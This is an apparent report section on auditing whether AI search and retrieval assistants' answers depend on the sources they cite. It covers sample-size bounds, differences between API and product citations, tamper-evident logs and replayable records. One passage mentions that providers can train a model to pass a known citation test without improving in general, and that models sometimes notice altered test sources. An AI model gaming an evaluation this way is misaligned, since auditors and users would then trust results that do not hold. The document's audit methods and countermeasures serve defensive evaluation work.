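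An auditor needs controls when testing commercial products, because their citations change even when nobody edits anything. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared the pages that three AI search products cited for the same commercial prompts on two consecutive days in June 2026. On average, 67% of the pages cited across the two days appeared on only one day. The benchmark had just 15 prompts, so the figure may not hold for other subjects, but an auditor could easily mistake ordinary variation of this size for the effect of an edit.

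### What each test needs

| Access | What the auditor can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The product alone | Support, variation between runs, and the effect of a user's suggestion | The product may retrieve different passages each time |
| Control of the retrieved passages | Planted phrases, changed facts and deleted passages | The auditor can compare only the written answers |
| Token probabilities | Leave-one-out scores, ContextCite, necessity and sufficiency | Closed frontier models don't provide the probabilities these tests need |
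| The model's parameters and internal states | Gradients, activation patching and exact replays | Normally possible only for open models or with the developer's help |

The tests of system prompts and tool outputs need control of those inputs as well.

An auditor may be able to control the passages without help from the company that made the model. For example, the lender could load an edited copy of its policy into a test version of the assistant. An auditor testing a public search engine would need the provider's cooperation.

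Getting access to the system can be a bigger obstacle than computing power, at least for small models. Khan and Bhuyan scored 36,690 records on free graphics processors from Kaggle, a data science site. The challenges in testing a wealth manager's retrieval assistant included getting access to its components and getting repeatable results, according to AI Verify Foundation's case study *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025).

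### How many citations to check

Suppose an auditor checks n independent citations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this gives an upper bound of 0.99%, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. With no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n. One failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need to check 473 citations and find only one failure to bring it back to 1%.

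These bounds cover only the failures that raters detect. If raters catch 80% of failures, the bound for 300 citations with no detected failures rises from 0.99% to about 1.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the citations are independent, and citations from one answer are not. A model that misreads a page may cite it five times, and a bad search can spoil a whole answer. A rough correction for answers with m citations each is

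effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r measures how strongly failures go together within an answer, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all or none). The values of r below are invented.

| 300 citations with no failures | Effective sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 300 questions | 300 | 1.0% |
| Ten from each of 30 questions, r = 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| Ten from each of 30 questions, r = 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

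An auditor who reports the first bound after collecting the last sample has overstated the evidence almost tenfold.

The simplest method is to check one randomly chosen citation from each of 300 questions. This gives every answer the same weight, however many citations it has, which can matter a lot. In Nguyen and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT's English answers averaged 32 citations, but the median was only about 10 to 12 because a few very long answers, mostly about medication and treatment guidelines, accounted for much of the total. The auditor should state on the certificate whether the rate is averaged over answers or citations.

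Auditors will usually find failures. Even the best model in Seo and colleagues' audit misrepresented its source in 12.3% of citations. If an auditor finds 36 failures in 300 independent citations (12%), the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 9% to 16%.

If the sample includes several citations per question, the auditor can get the interval by resampling whole questions. Khan and Bhuyan, whose answers contained up to seven claims each, did it this way:

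1. Draw questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims from each question together, along with their control runs.
3. Recalculate the rate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling doesn't work when there are no failures, because every new sample also has none and the interval is 0% to 0%. The auditor should then use the formula with the number of questions as n, which is the safe choice.

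Reporting results by subject requires more questions. If the 300 questions cover six subjects equally, each subject has 50, and 50 clean results give an upper bound of 5.8%. A hospital that needs a 1% bound for dosing questions has to sample about 300 of them.

### The product and the programming interface

Auditors often prefer to send questions through an API (programming interface) because software can then run the whole test. But the API may search and cite differently from the product people use.

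Jiang and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on ChatGPT, asked the same 80 questions 20 times on the website and 20 times through OpenAI's API. With GPT-5.5, only 23% of the pages that the API cited were among those that ChatGPT cited, and they covered just 13% of ChatGPT's citations. Adding every other page that the API listed and five pages of Google results raised the coverage to 26%. The match was better for websites, at 49%, because the API often found a different page on the same site. (Jiang and colleagues also counted supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to its references but may not display separately.)

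In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the API version of the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on 401 benchmark questions. When they pooled three runs of each, only 4% of the cited pages appeared in both. They conclude that the API's citations are not a valid proxy for the website's.

Part of this gap is ordinary variation. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same question twice on ChatGPT's website, only about 30% of the pages retrieved in either run appeared in both. An auditor should therefore compare the API's match with the product to the product's match with itself across runs. Chen and Koudas did this and found a much closer match. Of the pages cited in their API runs, 59% had also appeared in the live engines' answers from the last 14 days, compared with 65% when they compared the live answers with each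 other. This doesn't refute the other studies, because two weeks of answers give a page many chances to match and the questions were all commercial. Since results vary this much, an auditor should measure the match for the system being audited.

If a lender builds its assistant on the API, an auditor should test the API. An auditor of ChatGPT itself has to test the website or app and record which model produced each answer. In two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT silently switched to a fallback model after 14 and 16 runs.

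### When the system notices the test or changes

A model may notice an altered source and object to it in the answer, as the largest model in Abbas and colleagues' study often did. The auditor should count these answers separately, since a doctor who reads "20 mg, but this looks wrong" gets different information from one who reads "20 mg". Small, plausible changes make objections less likely, and genuine revisions are better still. If the hospital lowered a dose limit last year, the auditor can run the assistant once with the old guideline and once with the new one. Both documents are real, and the test reproduces the situation the hospital cares about.

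Providers can also train a model to pass a known test, such as the planting probe, without improving its citations in general. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues included in their evaluation kinds of information that were absent from the model's training, each in two differently worded templates. An auditor could keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

Updates are harder to handle because a certificate applies only to the system the auditor tested. Two of the four ChatGPT settings Jiang and colleagues studied disappeared before they had finished, leaving results for 32 of the 80 questions in one setting and 30 in the other. Changes to the search step matter too. Many systems find passages with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that software can compare. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that switching to another embedding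 model silently invalidates all earlier comparisons.

A certificate should therefore identify the versions of the model, system prompt, document collection and search settings, and lapse when any of them changes. Repeating a full audit each time would be expensive, but automatically rerunning a fixed set of perhaps 100 questions after each update could at least detect a large change. The AI Verify Foundation's case study also stresses automation as a way to handle constantly changing technology.

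### Logs and replayable records

An auditor with access to the provider's records doesn't have to rely on citations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists four things that a record of each answer must capture: the prompt, the retrieved context, the prompt template and the model configuration. The retrieved context includes the passages the system retrieved, their source documents, their similarity scores and the access rules that applied.

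In the loan case, such a log would reveal the rental record that the letter left out, but not that it caused the refusal.

An auditor can also use a log to disprove a citation to a page that never reached the model, such as one that a search step added afterwards. This check would have found nothing in Chen and Koudas's API runs, where ChatGPT's model cited only pages that its searches had returned.

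An auditor can trust an ordinary log only as much as the people who can edit it. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes logging software that makes later changes detectable. Each entry, such as a source, a retrieval or a model output, gets a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing one entry therefore breaks the chain from that point on. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change. Recording an entry took about 22 millionths of a second.

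This protects the record only once it exists, and Nakrani assumes that the system recorded events accurately. Nakrani notes that anyone who controls the storage could rebuild the entire chain. To prevent that, the company would have to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party. The chain also links an answer to everything the system retrieved for it, so it doesn't show which of ten passages affected the answer.

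A replayable record also stores enough to run the model again, including its exact version and, if it picks tokens at random, the random seed. Yu and colleagues replayed 1,863 runs of three open models and got the same tokens every time, with the underlying numbers differing by less than one part in a million. An exact replay confirms only that the record is complete. The record is mainly useful because it lets the auditor edit the input and run the model again, as the lender did when it removed the rental record.

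| Auditor's question | Citations | Retrieval log | Replayable record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a source back the answer? | Yes, after opening it | Yes, but the auditor has to find the right passage | Yes, with the same search |
| What else did the model receive? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the answer depend on a source? | No | No | Yes, after editing the input and rerunning |
| Has anyone altered the evidence? | No | Only if it is tamper-evident | Only if it is tamper-evident |

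For closed models, normally only the developer can run an exact replay, and nobody can once the developer has deleted the model. A regulator that wants to investigate complaints years later would have to require developers to keep old versions. Unlike most citations, logs contain users' questions and personal data, so a company can't simply publish them.

### Published audit standards

No prominent published audit standard tests whether a model's answers depend on the sources it cites. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tell auditors to evaluate how the customer assesses its outside providers and whether audits take place periodically, according to how critical the AI service is. These checks concern the audit process, and a company could do well on all of them without anyone having changed a retrieved passage and asked the model the same question again.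 The AI Verify Foundation's pilot comes closer because it tested a working retrieval application, but such a test doesn't necessarily examine what caused the application's answers.

An auditor who tests citations today has to publish the method along with the result, because "passed a citation audit" could mean that the links worked, that the pages supported the claims, or that the answers changed when the sources did.
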